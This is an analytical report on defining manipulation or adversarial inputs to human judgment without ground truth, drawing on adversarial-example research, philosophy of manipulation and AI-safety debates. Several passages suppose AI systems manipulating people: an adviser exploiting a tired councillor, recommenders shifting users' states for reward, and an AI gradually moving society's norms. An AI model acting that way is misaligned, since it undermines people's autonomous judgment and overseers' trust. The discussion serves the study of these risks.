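# Defining an adversarial input for human judgment when there is no ground truth

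## Why the definition used for classifiers does not carry over to human judgment

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, and an adversarial example is an input, usually a slightly altered one, that the classifier gives a label known to be wrong. A common example is a photograph of a vase that the program labels "cat" after someone has changed its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Some writers on AI safety have suggested that human judgment has a similar weakness, and that some arguments, plans and appeals may win a person's assent through a flaw in how that person judges rather than on their merits. In this report, such an input is called an exploit of judgment, and the person whose assent it wins is called the judge. The judge may be a voter, a buyer, an overseer or someone paid to rate an AI system's answers.

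The definition used for classifiers includes a reference standard, meaning whatever people compare a verdict with when they call it mistaken. Anyone can check a classifier's label for a vase by looking at the vase. When a person judges whether a moral argument is sound or a plan is wise, there may be nothing to check the verdict against except what that same person would conclude after more thought. A reference standard is needed to tell an exploit from a good argument or a truth that sounded absurd at first, because all of them can change a person's mind.

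### Where the true label comes from

Write f for the classifier, x for an ordinary input and y for its true label. An adversarial example is an input x′ for which

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The left-hand condition keeps x′ close to x by requiring that some measure of distance, such as the largest change to any one pixel, stay within a small limit ε. The right-hand condition requires the classifier's answer to be wrong. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) describes finding such inputs as a search for the smallest perturbation r that, applied to a given x, produces a desired result. The search takes little computation because it uses the same method as training. Engineers train a network by computing how its error would change with each internal parameter and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. An attacker instead computes how the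 error would change with each pixel and adjusts the picture to increase it.

The two conditions don't specify where y comes from. They also use a single y for both pictures, which assumes that x′ still shows whatever x showed. People supply the label and confirm that the assumption holds. *Adversarial Examples*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, states that a program can search for inputs that produce a large error but cannot certify that it has found an adversarial example, because the term applies only when the input still looks normal to us.

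The usual defence makes the same assumption. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, whose work the essay recounts, choose the parameters θ that minimise the average, over labelled pictures, of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the error and δ is the attacker's change. The label y stays fixed while δ varies. That is reasonable for a small ε and becomes false for a large one. When Madry and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that they had hardened in this way, its performance held up until ε reached about 4, and by then the search was deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. A person shown the altered digit would relabel it. The classifier that calls it a 7 has made no mistake, so even the size of the permitted change depends on human eyes.

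In a comment on *Adversarial Examples*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, argued that training a system to recognise good situations by this method needs true labels for situations quite unlike any that people have already judged, so one cannot copy the label of the nearest familiar case. Asking people directly would be slow and costly, and Dai added that it would be "scary" if people's own values already had adversarial examples. In that case, the person whose judgment is under attack also supplies the label. Let f be the judge and y the judge's own verdict on x′. The condition f(x′) ≠ y then becomes f(x′) ≠ f(x′), which no input satisfies. One can rescue the condition by letting y stand for the judge's verdict at another time or in better conditions, but then somebody has to say which time or conditions, and why that verdict should override this one.

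### Why experiments on vision escape the problem

Researchers have found adversarial images that affect people. These experiments extend the definition to human perception, where there is still a ground truth, but not to human judgment.

In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) describe a study they published with colleagues in *Nature Communications*. The team made two altered copies of a picture, for example of a vase, one that a neural network confidently labelled a cat and one that it labelled a truck. Participants saw the two copies together and had to answer a question such as "Which image is more cat-like?" Neither looked anything like a cat, and participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily. But they picked the copy labelled a cat reliably more often than the 50% expected by chance, even when no pixel had changed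 by more than 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The effect is slight, since, as Elsayed and Mozer note, people still clearly see a vase in the images that the network mislabels.

*Adversarial Examples* reports that Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo obtained a much stronger effect in 2023. They hardened image classifiers against perturbations of size 1, 3 or 10, then attacked them with perturbations of up to 30. Size here is the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures in the space of all pixel values. Two photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, are typically about 130 apart, and the greatest possible distance at this resolution (224 by 224 pixels in three colours, with values from 0 to 1) is √(3 × 224²), or about 388. Changes that altered the classifiers' answers also altered the answers of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds.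 Random changes of size 30 had no effect on people.

In both studies, the experimenters could identify error or bias because they had something to compare the participant's answer with. They knew what the original photograph showed, and they also had a chance rate of 50 per cent or a control group of random perturbations. Sometimes participants can check their own answers by taking a longer look. The *'adversarial examples (human)' directory* on gwern.net lists a 2018 paper by Elsayed and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. The qualification "time-limited" matters because a hurried viewer's answer can be wrong by the standard of an unhurried viewer's. An argument has no original photograph to check against, and longer thought can't be relied on in the way a longer look can, because it usually means meeting more arguments, any of which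 could also be an exploit.

### The councillor and the clinics

In a hypothetical case, a rural district council is considering a proposal to replace the district's two village clinics with one hospital. A councillor opposes the proposal, but after an hour with an AI adviser she supports it. She can give her reasons, and she does not feel tricked.

Two histories fit this description. In one, the adviser showed her records of patients whom the clinics had been unable to treat, and she saw that her picture of the clinics was out of date. In the other, the adviser worked out what moves her, opened with the story of a single death, and brought up the case for the clinics only when she was too tired to follow it. Her verdict before the hour is the same in both histories, and so is her verdict after it. Her support for the hospital rests on several kinds of claim, which lack a label for different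 reasons, so whether either verdict was wrong depends on which part of it one examines.

Some of the questions are about facts that are hard to check, such as how many patients die each year because help is too far away or too basic. There is a true answer, so y exists and f(x′) ≠ y makes sense, although nobody on the council can evaluate it this month. The classifier definition fits these questions best, but even here it picks out the wrong thing. The councillor could reach the right number because the adviser flattered her, or the wrong number because an honest study drew an unlucky sample. A true label would reveal her errors without showing which of her beliefs came from exploits. With the vase, the closeness condition largely prevents this problem. A shift of 2 levels in 255 gives nobody a reason to say "cat", so a changed answer must come from a flaw. An hour of conversation is not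 a tiny perturbation of anything. The nearest counterpart would be an irrelevant change, meaning one in wording, order or circumstances that the judge agrees should not affect the verdict, and most of what an adviser says in an hour is not of that kind.

Her verdict also depends on predictions, such as whether the hospital will find enough doctors and whether old people will make the journey. The results will partly settle these questions, but they won't provide a correct label for the decision, because a plan's success depends partly on luck. If the council builds the hospital, nobody will observe the same ten years with the clinics still open. The council has to vote before any of the evidence arrives, and someone would need to raise the alarm about an exploit by then too.

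The councillor's verdict also depends on values. Even if everyone agreed on the deaths and the staffing, she would still have to weigh better surgery for a few against a familiar nurse within walking distance for many. Some philosophers hold that such questions have true answers and others deny it. Those who think there are true answers disagree about what they are and how to find them. For this part of her verdict, the correct answer y that the definition requires either doesn't exist or is disputed, and neither an audit nor a delay will supply it.

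### The 2018 exchange

Dai raised the case of values in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* in December 2018. He wrote that machine-learning systems tend to fail on adversarial examples and on inputs unlike their training data, and he saw no reason to expect better of human "value functions" (whatever in a person judges how good a situation is). He was also concerned about AI systems that sincerely try to help. In working out what people most want, such a system might in effect be searching for inputs that break their values, and it might produce moral arguments that are "wrong but extremely persuasive". In a deliberate attack, Dai argued, the attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the new values, but the defender has no such measure because it is unclear how to tell manipulation from useful information.

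A commenter pointed out that an image classifier can be wrong by comparison with our judgment or with the facts, and asked how a value system could be misaligned with itself. When an AI is being aligned with someone's values, the commenter argued, those values are the ground truth. If there is an objective morality behind them, the AI should be aligned with that instead. Values might be inconsistent or changeable, but to the commenter those seemed to be different problems.

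Dai replied that he was not sure how to think about this formally. His intuition was that a person's values make sense only in a small region of possible situations and are more or less random outside it, and that it would be odd to treat the random part as what the person really values. The commenter said he would expect to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, not to rank them at random. If someone talked him into a ranking, that would probably have changed his beliefs about the situations, not his values. He also asked by what standard a random ranking would be wrong if his values did produce one. Dai partly agreed. He suggested that values may apply to our mental models of the world, so that in a sufficiently alien situation the model fails and the values produce no verdict. But he held that some values are plainly more arbitrary than others, and that one caused by a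 cosmic ray striking the brain is more arbitrary than one with a deep philosophical justification. He looked to philosophical reasoning to find the right way to extend the less arbitrary values.

The commenter seems to have the stronger argument about the definition. The randomness of human judgment in unfamiliar situations may be a good reason to distrust a verdict, but it does not identify a mistake, and philosophical reasoning is itself a human judgment of the kind under suspicion. Dai's worry could still be valid, but it needs a reference standard that his post did not supply.

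Another participant, who described himself as one of the main advocates of a particular approach to AI alignment, granted that people have inputs on which they behave "badly" ("from the perspective of our endorsed idealizations"), and asked what the analogy with machine learning added to that. Dai answered that it had changed his estimate of how much goes wrong. He had gone from expecting rare bugs to expecting a small region of good sense surrounded by bad behaviour. The phrase in brackets is useful for the definition, though neither man developed it. It compares the judge with the judge as she would approve of being, and so relies on reflective endorsement, the approval that a person gives, or would give, to a judgment after considering it under stated good conditions. The definition still needs to state those conditions.

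Rohin Shah, who wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter, thought the analogy was weaker than it looks. People can reason explicitly and have some knowledge of what they know, which should help them notice when they face an adversarial input. He expected quick intuitions about value to be badly wrong in unfamiliar surroundings but saw no clear reason to expect the same of careful reasoning. Dai answered that intuition and reasoning do check each other, but both can err in the same direction, or one can be confident enough to override the other. He added that a check that holds against human persuaders might not hold against a much stronger search, and that there were probably arguments that fool explicit reasoning the way altered pixels fool a classifier. Shah agreed on balance, but noted that people have used explicit reasoning successfully far from the environment in which it evolved, whereas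 image classifiers fail on pictures very close to the ones they trained on.

Neither of them had experiments to cite, and they disagreed about how often exploits would succeed. Shah's point is a serious one on that question, but it does not help define an exploit, because a person who uses careful reasoning to detect exploits still has to know what counts as one.

### What a definition has to do

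The clinic case suggests three demands on any replacement for f(x′) ≠ y.

A definition of an adversarial input for human judgment must not class surprising truths as exploits. A surprising truth is a correct claim that careful people reject when they first meet it, and the history of science and morals contains enough of them to make misclassification more than a theoretical risk. If a machine adviser completely changes a councillor's mind within an hour, and her colleagues find her new view shocking, the adviser may still have shown her something true and important, so these facts are not enough to establish an exploit.

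The definition must also cover exploits that leave the judge content. A definition that relied on regret or complaint, which are natural signs of an exploit, would miss the most thorough ones. In an extreme example from Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, everyone lives permanently on recreational drugs without side effects, and it seems unlikely that anyone would stop to check whether this was what they had wanted. The councillor might be equally pleased with her vote a year later under either history. This requirement is in tension with the previous one. To cover exploits that leave the judge content, a definition has to let something other than her present satisfaction count against her verdict. If that is the opinion of people who still hold her old view, the definition will also treat surprising truths as exploits.

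Finally, someone other than the accuser must be able to check whether the definition applies. Opponents of the hospital have a motive to say that the adviser manipulated her, and the adviser's makers have a motive to deny it. If the accuser's only evidence of an exploit is a conviction that she reached the wrong conclusion, the accuser is just restating the disagreement about the hospital. A usable definition would rest on evidence both sides can inspect, such as the transcript of the hour, the sources behind the adviser's figures, or the verdicts of other people who heard the same case put differently. A councillor who voted for the clinics and one who voted for the hospital should be able to agree from that evidence on whether the adviser exploited their colleague's judgment, while still disagreeing about the vote.

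## What philosophical definitions of manipulation use in place of truth

Philosophers mostly discuss exploits of judgment under the name "manipulation". They place it between coercion, which works by force or threats, and rational persuasion, which changes someone's mind with reasons and evidence she can examine. But some influence that falls between the two is not manipulation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, a man who dresses up for an interview gives the interviewer little rational basis for thinking well of him, yet it would be odd to call this manipulation. To separate manipulation from harmless influence, a definition must compare the influence, or its effect on the judge, with some standard. Some of the standards philosophers propose need no true label, but others still rely on one, described in different terms.

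### Bypassing reason and escaping notice

On one view, manipulation is influence that bypasses the target's reason. The clearest example is a hypothetical case in which subliminal advertising works as well as people commonly suppose, and an unnoticed "Drink Coke" makes viewers buy the drink without deliberating. This case can be classified as manipulation without knowing whether Coke is worth buying, because the reference standard is a normal process of deliberation, which the advertisement bypasses.

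Real tactics rarely bypass deliberation completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten things Irving might do to get Tonya to do what he wants, including making her feel guilty, nagging, exaggerating the advantages of his plan and making her doubt her own judgment. Tonya keeps deliberating through all ten. The councillor also keeps deliberating during her hour with the adviser, in both versions of the clinic case.

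A broader definition counts any non-rational influence on deliberation as manipulation, but it covers too much. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may tell a smoker nothing new, and they work by fright, but they don't seem obviously manipulative. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule also relies on feeling, by inviting the listener to imagine being on the receiving end. A defender could reply that fear of a real danger is rational, which would exempt the warnings. But then somebody has to decide which fears are rational, and that depends on how dangerous the thing is. The pictures probably seem legitimate because nearly everyone accepts that smoking kills. If equally frightening pictures appeared on a leaflet against vaccination, most doctors would call the leaflet manipulative, even though the pictures would affect the reader in the same way.

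Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A surgeon can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that more patients choose the operation when they hear the survival rate. A patient who doesn't notice the effect of the wording is under a hidden influence. This definition replaces truth with the judge's awareness as the reference standard, and someone can investigate that awareness without knowing whether the operation is wise. Councillors on both sides could check whether their colleague noticed that the adviser waited until she was tired to present the case for the clinics.

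Guilt trips and nagging are the standard counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because most people call them manipulative and they are hard to miss. Some philosophers have answered that only the manipulator's intention has to be secret, and Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator could plausibly deny it. But a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim. Being hidden also doesn't distinguish exploits of judgment from ordinary arguments, because much of what makes any argument effective goes unnoticed. A table of patients' records isn't a trick just because the councillor probably couldn't say why it moved her more than the same figures in a paragraph would have.

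### Faulty by whose standard?

Another family of definitions treats manipulation as trickery. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion and jealousy. Robert Noggle generalised from such cases in 1996, arguing that beliefs, desires and emotions each have norms or ideals, and that a manipulator tries to make someone's states fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. Claudia Mills had described manipulation in 1995 as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. Anne Barnhill added in 2014 that targets typically fall short in ways that are not in their self-interest.

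These accounts need a standard for "faulty", and their defenders disagree about what it should be. Suppose that the adviser's story of a single death leaves the councillor afraid of another. If "faulty" means objectively faulty, as Jason Hanna argues it should, someone must work out whether her fear is out of proportion. That depends on the unknown number of deaths and on the values that divide the council, so the label y is missing for her fear, just as it was for her verdict.

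Mills and Noggle avoided this by making the influencer's own opinion the standard. Mills's manipulator knows that the reasons are bad, and Noggle's tries to induce a state that the manipulator regards as faulty. We then only have to find out what the adviser believed about its own story, without settling the question of the hospital. The political theorist Keith Dowding similarly rules out, for democratic debate, any appeal to reasons the speaker doesn't accept or to emotions the speaker doesn't share.

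On the subjective version, a sincere fanatic cannot manipulate anyone. A preacher who terrifies children with a hell he believes in is trying to give them what he takes to be true beliefs and fitting fear, so he does not manipulate them, however skilfully he picks his moment. The subjective version also errs in the opposite direction, because an adviser that offered a sound argument while thinking it unsound would be manipulating, although the argument has no defect for the councillor to fall for. Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent about whose standard counts. For defining an exploit, the subjective version seems less useful than the objective one, because it classifies speakers by their honesty, whatever the input is like. The objective version does depend on the input, but it can't be applied where there is no ground-truth label.

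### Pressure and the reasons a person has

Neither version of the trickery account covers nagging or emotional blackmail well, since the target may end up with no false belief or unfitting emotion. Other philosophers therefore treat manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The reference standard here is how hard the pressure is to resist. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver draw the line between manipulation and coercion at incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them.

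Manipulation does not require pressure, since Iago relies on misdirection, and most writers on pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation among several. Pressure also has limited bearing on exploits of judgment, because it can make people comply without convincing them, as when Faden's patient swallows the pill and still doubts the doctor. In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to unite trickery and pressure with the view that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. In trickery the mistake is a faulty mental state, and in pressure it is a choice against the target's own better judgment. The reference standard for pressure is therefore what the target thinks best at the time. That standard fits a parent who buys the phone while thinking it a bad idea, but it cannot identify an exploit that has changed what the judge thinks best, as the councillor's hour did. The Stanford Encyclopedia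 of Philosophy also treats it as an open question whether manipulative pressure works through choices against one's better judgment.

Massimo Renzo's account, also from 2025, comes closest to what the clinic case needs. It says that a manipulator uses the target's ability to reason and intentionally interferes with her efforts to respond adequately to her reasons for action. She may then fail to do what she has reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. The second possibility includes a councillor who reaches the right answer because of flattery, which comparing her answer with a true label would not detect. Both sides could agree that flattery is no reason to build a hospital. The story of the death is relevant, so they would have to agree on how much weight it deserves, which would be much harder.

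Renzo's account also has to specify which reasons count. If they are the reasons that hold given all the facts, the account needs the ground truth that the council lacks. If they are the reasons the councillor has given her present beliefs, an adviser could plant false beliefs in her and later reason impeccably from them, and the account would not count that later reasoning as manipulation. Emotional blackmail is hard to explain on either reading, because a friend who threatens to sulk gives Tonya a real reason to give in, and she responds to it. Moti Gorin and Michael Klenk instead ask whether the influencer cared about giving reasons when choosing the method.

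Some philosophers take the counterexamples as evidence that no definition will work. In the opening chapter of his book on manipulation, *An Elusive Concept* (2025), Shlomo Cohen reviews the existing accounts, finds difficulties in all of them and raises the suspicion that manipulation "is not to be captured by a definition at all". He then treats it as a cluster of features, such as playing on psychological weaknesses and not being transparent, that cases share to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), also doubts that one definition could cover every case. His test cases include a father who tells his adult child that raising children "wasn't always a lot of fun" and that he may not live much longer, and a campaign advertisement that sets accurate but out-of-context quotations to terrifying music.

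Sunstein also asks whether people who disagree over what "manipulation" means are disagreeing about intuitions, usage or what the majority thinks. He suggests that defining the word is something like interpretation in the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's sense, which means finding a reading that fits existing practice and shows it in a good light. This matters because philosophers test their definitions against a shared sense of which cases are manipulative. If that sense depends partly on whether people approve of the outcome, as it seems to with the pictures of smoking and vaccination, then a definition that fits it perfectly will also depend partly on their approval.

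### Measuring four features of AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) leaves the choice between these accounts open. It describes four features that a definition might use (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and reviews ways to measure each in a system whose designers never meant it to manipulate anyone.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase the system's reward in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram, a graph with separate nodes for the system's decisions, the relevant features of the world and the reward. If a path runs from a decision to the reward through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to influence that state. For instance, a recommender shows post a₁ to a user in state s₁ and receives reward r₁. If engineers train it to maximise the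 sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, it can increase that sum by changing the user's later states s₂ and s₃ into ones that yield more reward. The diagram shows which influences would increase the reward, but not whether the system exerts them. Drawing the diagram also requires engineers to separate a user's beliefs from her preferences, and a trained system may not represent people in that way.

Intent is meant to separate a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a harmful covert message that a system sends once while trying actions at random. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The tests they review compare an action with its alternatives according to the system's own goals and its own model of the world. A language model's goals and world model are implicit and hard to extract, and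 researchers had not agreed on a measure of intent or a threshold for it. The subjective version of the trickery account has the same problem when the influencer is a machine, because it depends on what the machine believes about its own arguments.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask people whether they are aware, but people may be mistaken about how the system works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear whether awareness requires knowing that the system is running, how it reaches its decisions, or how engineers trained it. Carroll and colleagues still think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. This rules out nagging as a counterexample, but it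 requires classifying a teenager's nagging for a phone as coercion.

The fourth feature, harm, is the one that requires a value judgment. On one definition they discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. Measuring this requires a baseline. If the baseline is the person as she was at the start, every large change counts as harm, including learning the news. If it is the person she would have become without the system, researchers must decide what "without" means for a recommender (a random feed, a chronological one or a competitor's) and whether the changes she would have gone through anyway were good. The councillor, left alone, would presumably have gone on opposing the hospital, but the council disagrees about whether that would have been better. An adviser that quietly steered her towards a correct view could have all three of the other features,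 so they can't separate harmful steering from helpful steering.

### Byrnes's argument that the distinction has no precise form

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes goes further than Cohen. He wants to give future AI systems a motive not to manipulate people, so he needs a definition of manipulation that still holds when a very capable system looks for ways around it. He currently guesses that no such definition exists, or at least none useful for this purpose.

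Byrnes argues that we tend to perceive a person's will as the origin of what she does, with no cause behind it. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the act back through her to Bob's will and stop there, so we say Bob manipulated her. But Bob's will also has causes, and so do her own deepest desires, which are shaped by things like her biology and circumstances. Byrnes concludes that the intuitive idea of manipulation depends on a false picture of the mind. He expects the idea to become less and less useful to a system that could predict people very well, because the system would model every desire as the predictable effect of something else.

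He adds that "counsel" and "manipulation" are partly words of praise and blame. People who learn to influence others read books with titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People* and think of what they do as inspiration or leadership. An AI system with its own aim might likewise regard each step as helpful advice while gradually shifting a society's norms towards that aim.

Byrnes then looks for a replacement among formal proposals. One defines an agent as something whose ends are easier to predict than its means, but a person brainwashed into wanting paperclips, who then devised a clever plan to make them, would still qualify. Another penalises an AI for having large effects on people's goals, but this would also penalise good advice. He also rejects an AI that is indifferent to what people end up wanting, because he thinks such an AI would be a poor teacher.

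The argument about free will is the weaker of the two, because none of the philosophical definitions above mentions an uncaused choice. Even if every event has a cause, there is still a fact about whether a patient noticed the surgeon's wording or a speaker believed his own argument. The argument about praise and blame is harder to dismiss, because disagreement over which frightening pictures are legitimate follows the pattern Byrnes describes.

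### The replies

One commenter made the first of these points by defining deception without reference to free will. In this definition, A deceives H by communicating falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give H incorrect beliefs, and H acts on those beliefs in a way that serves A's preferences. Byrnes answered that particular examples need not mention free will, but that a lifetime of thinking in those terms affects how people understand the whole concept. The commenter's definition works, but only where someone can say which beliefs are incorrect, so it doesn't cover the councillor's values.

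As a stopgap, Max Harms proposes penalising an AI for changing a person's values from what they would have been had it done nothing. Byrnes objected that even true facts change what people want, though he conceded that this might be an overstatement. Harms defended the plan by separating final goals from the steps towards them. An AI may tell him that a shop is closed, which changes his plan to go there, but it may not tell him intense stories about the suffering of pigs that change how much he cares about pigs. In the clinic case, Harms's rule would let the adviser show the patients' records but forbid it to change how much the councillor values a nearby nurse. The rule does not depend on any truth about values, but it prohibits every successful moral argument, including those that convey a surprising truth. Harms himself calls the plan a bad choice for a similar reason.

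Another commenter proposed sorting changes of mind by whether a person would trust them in advance. The idea comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which one can write as

P(A | P′(A) = r) = r,

where P is a person's present degree of belief and P′ is her later one. If she learned that she would later believe A to degree r, she should believe it to that degree now. The principle fails for later opinions that she expects to form while drunk, or after someone has undermined her trust in her own memory, and the commenter called changes of that kind illegitimate. The commenter admitted that this is a convenient term and not an account of what makes a change legitimate, and expected the full answer to be as complex as human values are. Byrnes agreed that the word was more helpful than "manipulation", but did not think it supplied the precise definition he wanted.

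Another suggested test is whether the outcome depends on the listener. An AI that wants everyone to choose pink ponies will tailor its arguments so that every listener does, even those who hate horses, whereas an AI that gives honest counsel will lead different people to different choices. This test needs no true label, and someone could try it on the clinic adviser by having the adviser talk to many councillors with different priorities. If all of them came to support the hospital, including those who cared most about a nearby nurse, that would be suspicious. The commenter acknowledged that good advice sometimes produces agreement. On questions of fact it should, so agreement there would be weak evidence of manipulation.

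Others appealed to consent. One commenter noted that people agree to therapy and coaching that would otherwise count as manipulation, so at least some cases are clear. Another replied that a fair number of people who consent to a coach or therapist later feel manipulated, because consent given beforehand is only a prediction about what the changes will be like.

The longest disagreement was over whether a person's own judgment would be good enough in practice. One participant proposed telling an AI not to do anything its user would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases. If an honest AI then talked the user into wanting a future full of pink ponies, the user would evidently be happy with ponies. An opponent replied that, looking at the plan from outside, he expected an AI aiming at ponies to manipulate him severely, even though he would never call it that during the conversation.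 Both took the user's own standards as the test, but they disagreed about whether to apply them before the conversation or during it.

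## The person's own verdict on reflection as the standard

A definition that relies on a person's own standards can settle when to apply them by naming a procedure for reflection. Write J(x) for the verdict a person gives when she has just met the input x, and R(p, x) for the verdict she would give if she then went through procedure p. The procedure might be as modest as a night's sleep or as demanding as learning every relevant fact. If x wins her assent, it is an exploit when

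J(x) ≠ R(p, x).

An input can satisfy this condition, unlike f(x′) ≠ f(x′), because its two sides describe the same person at different times. Applying it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer or the person to feel regret now. It also treats surprising truths correctly. Many people reject the right answer to the Monty Hall probability puzzle, then accept it after working it through. Their two verdicts differ, but the answer didn't exploit them, because they rejected it at first.

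Like the true label it replaces, the condition counts an honest study with an unlucky sample as an exploit, and it misses flattery that leads a person to a view she would keep. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes discusses a variant in which an AI manipulates a person if it pushes her away from what an idealized copy of her would conclude, given unlimited time and good circumstances, and counsels her if it pushes her towards that conclusion. This variant avoids blaming an adviser for a mistake the person had already made, but the unlucky study still pushes her the wrong way. At best, the comparison finds verdicts that a person wouldn't stand by, without showing how x produced them.

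### Where the standard comes from

Philosophers developed the idea for other purposes and with quite different procedures in mind. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him to act, so when he takes it, he acts against a will he regards as his own. Gerald Dworkin similarly argued that a person is autonomous when she can reflect on her desires and either accept them or try to change them. Here p is little more than asking her whether she approves of the desires that move her.

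John Rawls described a longer procedure in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her considered judgments about particular cases, leaving out those she made hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when she stood to gain. She then looks for principles that explain the rest. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises one or the other, continuing until they all fit. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. He was asking how to justify a conception of justice, but the procedure could also supply R for a verdict about a hospital.

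Ideal-adviser theories go further and imagine improving the person as well as her opinions. In Peter Railton's 1986 example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and on Railton's account that makes clear fluids good for him. Michael Smith proposed in 1994 that we have reason to do what we would advise ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and he expected fully rational people to converge on the same advice.

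In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea to everyone at once by proposing that a very advanced AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". In his later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what existing people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did, considered all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would act on those wishes only to the extent that most people would want the same things under those conditions.

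Lonnie's case makes the standard look easy to apply because he has one settled aim, to feel better, and one mistaken belief about how to achieve it. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) warns against generalising from such cases. He examines the view, long his best guess, that what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value after some idealization. He argues that correcting errors about means is the simple part. People's values are a tangle of conflicting desires, intuitions and habits, and reflection is supposed to make them coherent. There is no fixed list of a person's values beforehand to check the result against.

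### Endorsement after the fact

Brainwashing is the plainest counterexample. If x is thorough enough, the person begins procedure p with the values x gave her, reflects using those values, approves of them, and perhaps feels grateful. J(x) and R(p, x) then agree, so the standard misses the worst exploits. Frankfurt accepted something like this about free action, arguing in 1975 that if someone identifies with the desires that move him, it doesn't matter what caused him to identify with them. Dworkin instead required that a person's approval of her desires be free of influences such as hypnotic suggestion and manipulation. That is a sensible condition on autonomy, but using it to define manipulation would be circular.

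Even without brainwashing, people can approve after the fact of an outcome they had rejected. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they reported only afterwards brought the total to no more than 26%. Unlimited time and clearly different faces raised immediate detection to 27% at most. Raters found the explanations for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they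 had picked a blonde.

Few people have a considered view about a stranger's face, so the later experiment on moral opinions is more relevant. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a questionnaire on a clipboard. Participants rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half saw general moral principles, and the rest saw issues then in the Swedish news. When participants turned the first page over the back of the clipboard, a lightly glued slip came off and exposed reversed versions of some statements beside their original ratings. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenters asked participants to read aloud and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

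Participants corrected, or later claimed to have noticed, 47.2% of the reversals (44.4% for principles and 50.0% for current issues). Most participants (69%) accepted at least one reversal. Three raters, working from transcripts with the direction of the rating removed, judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching reversals than the rest. Participants missed 31.4% of the reversals even for ratings at the ends of the scale.

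The rates vary a good deal between studies. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017), participants corrected 61% of the altered answers, but 72% of participants missed at least one of three. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents caught about a tenth of the swaps at the time, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed, so some people may see a change and keep quiet. In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people rating AI answers objected to only 9% of 200 swaps, although 40% of the people showed some awareness of the manipulation. Wu also cites earlier work in which reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote, which suggests that people don't always accept the swaps just to be polite.

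Let J be the reversed opinion and let p consist of explaining one's opinion to an interviewer. In more than half of Hall and colleagues' trials, R agreed with J, though nobody had offered the participant any argument for the new view. Asking whether someone can give her reasons and stands by them is therefore a very poor test for an exploit, and the councillor in the clinic case passes it under both histories. We can learn much less from the experiments about longer reflection, because the interviews were short and participants believed that they were reporting a view they already held. A person who spent a week on the question, or who heard about the glued slip, might well return to her first answer. The researchers could also identify the reversal only because they had the original rating, which shows what someone thought but may not show what she should have thought.

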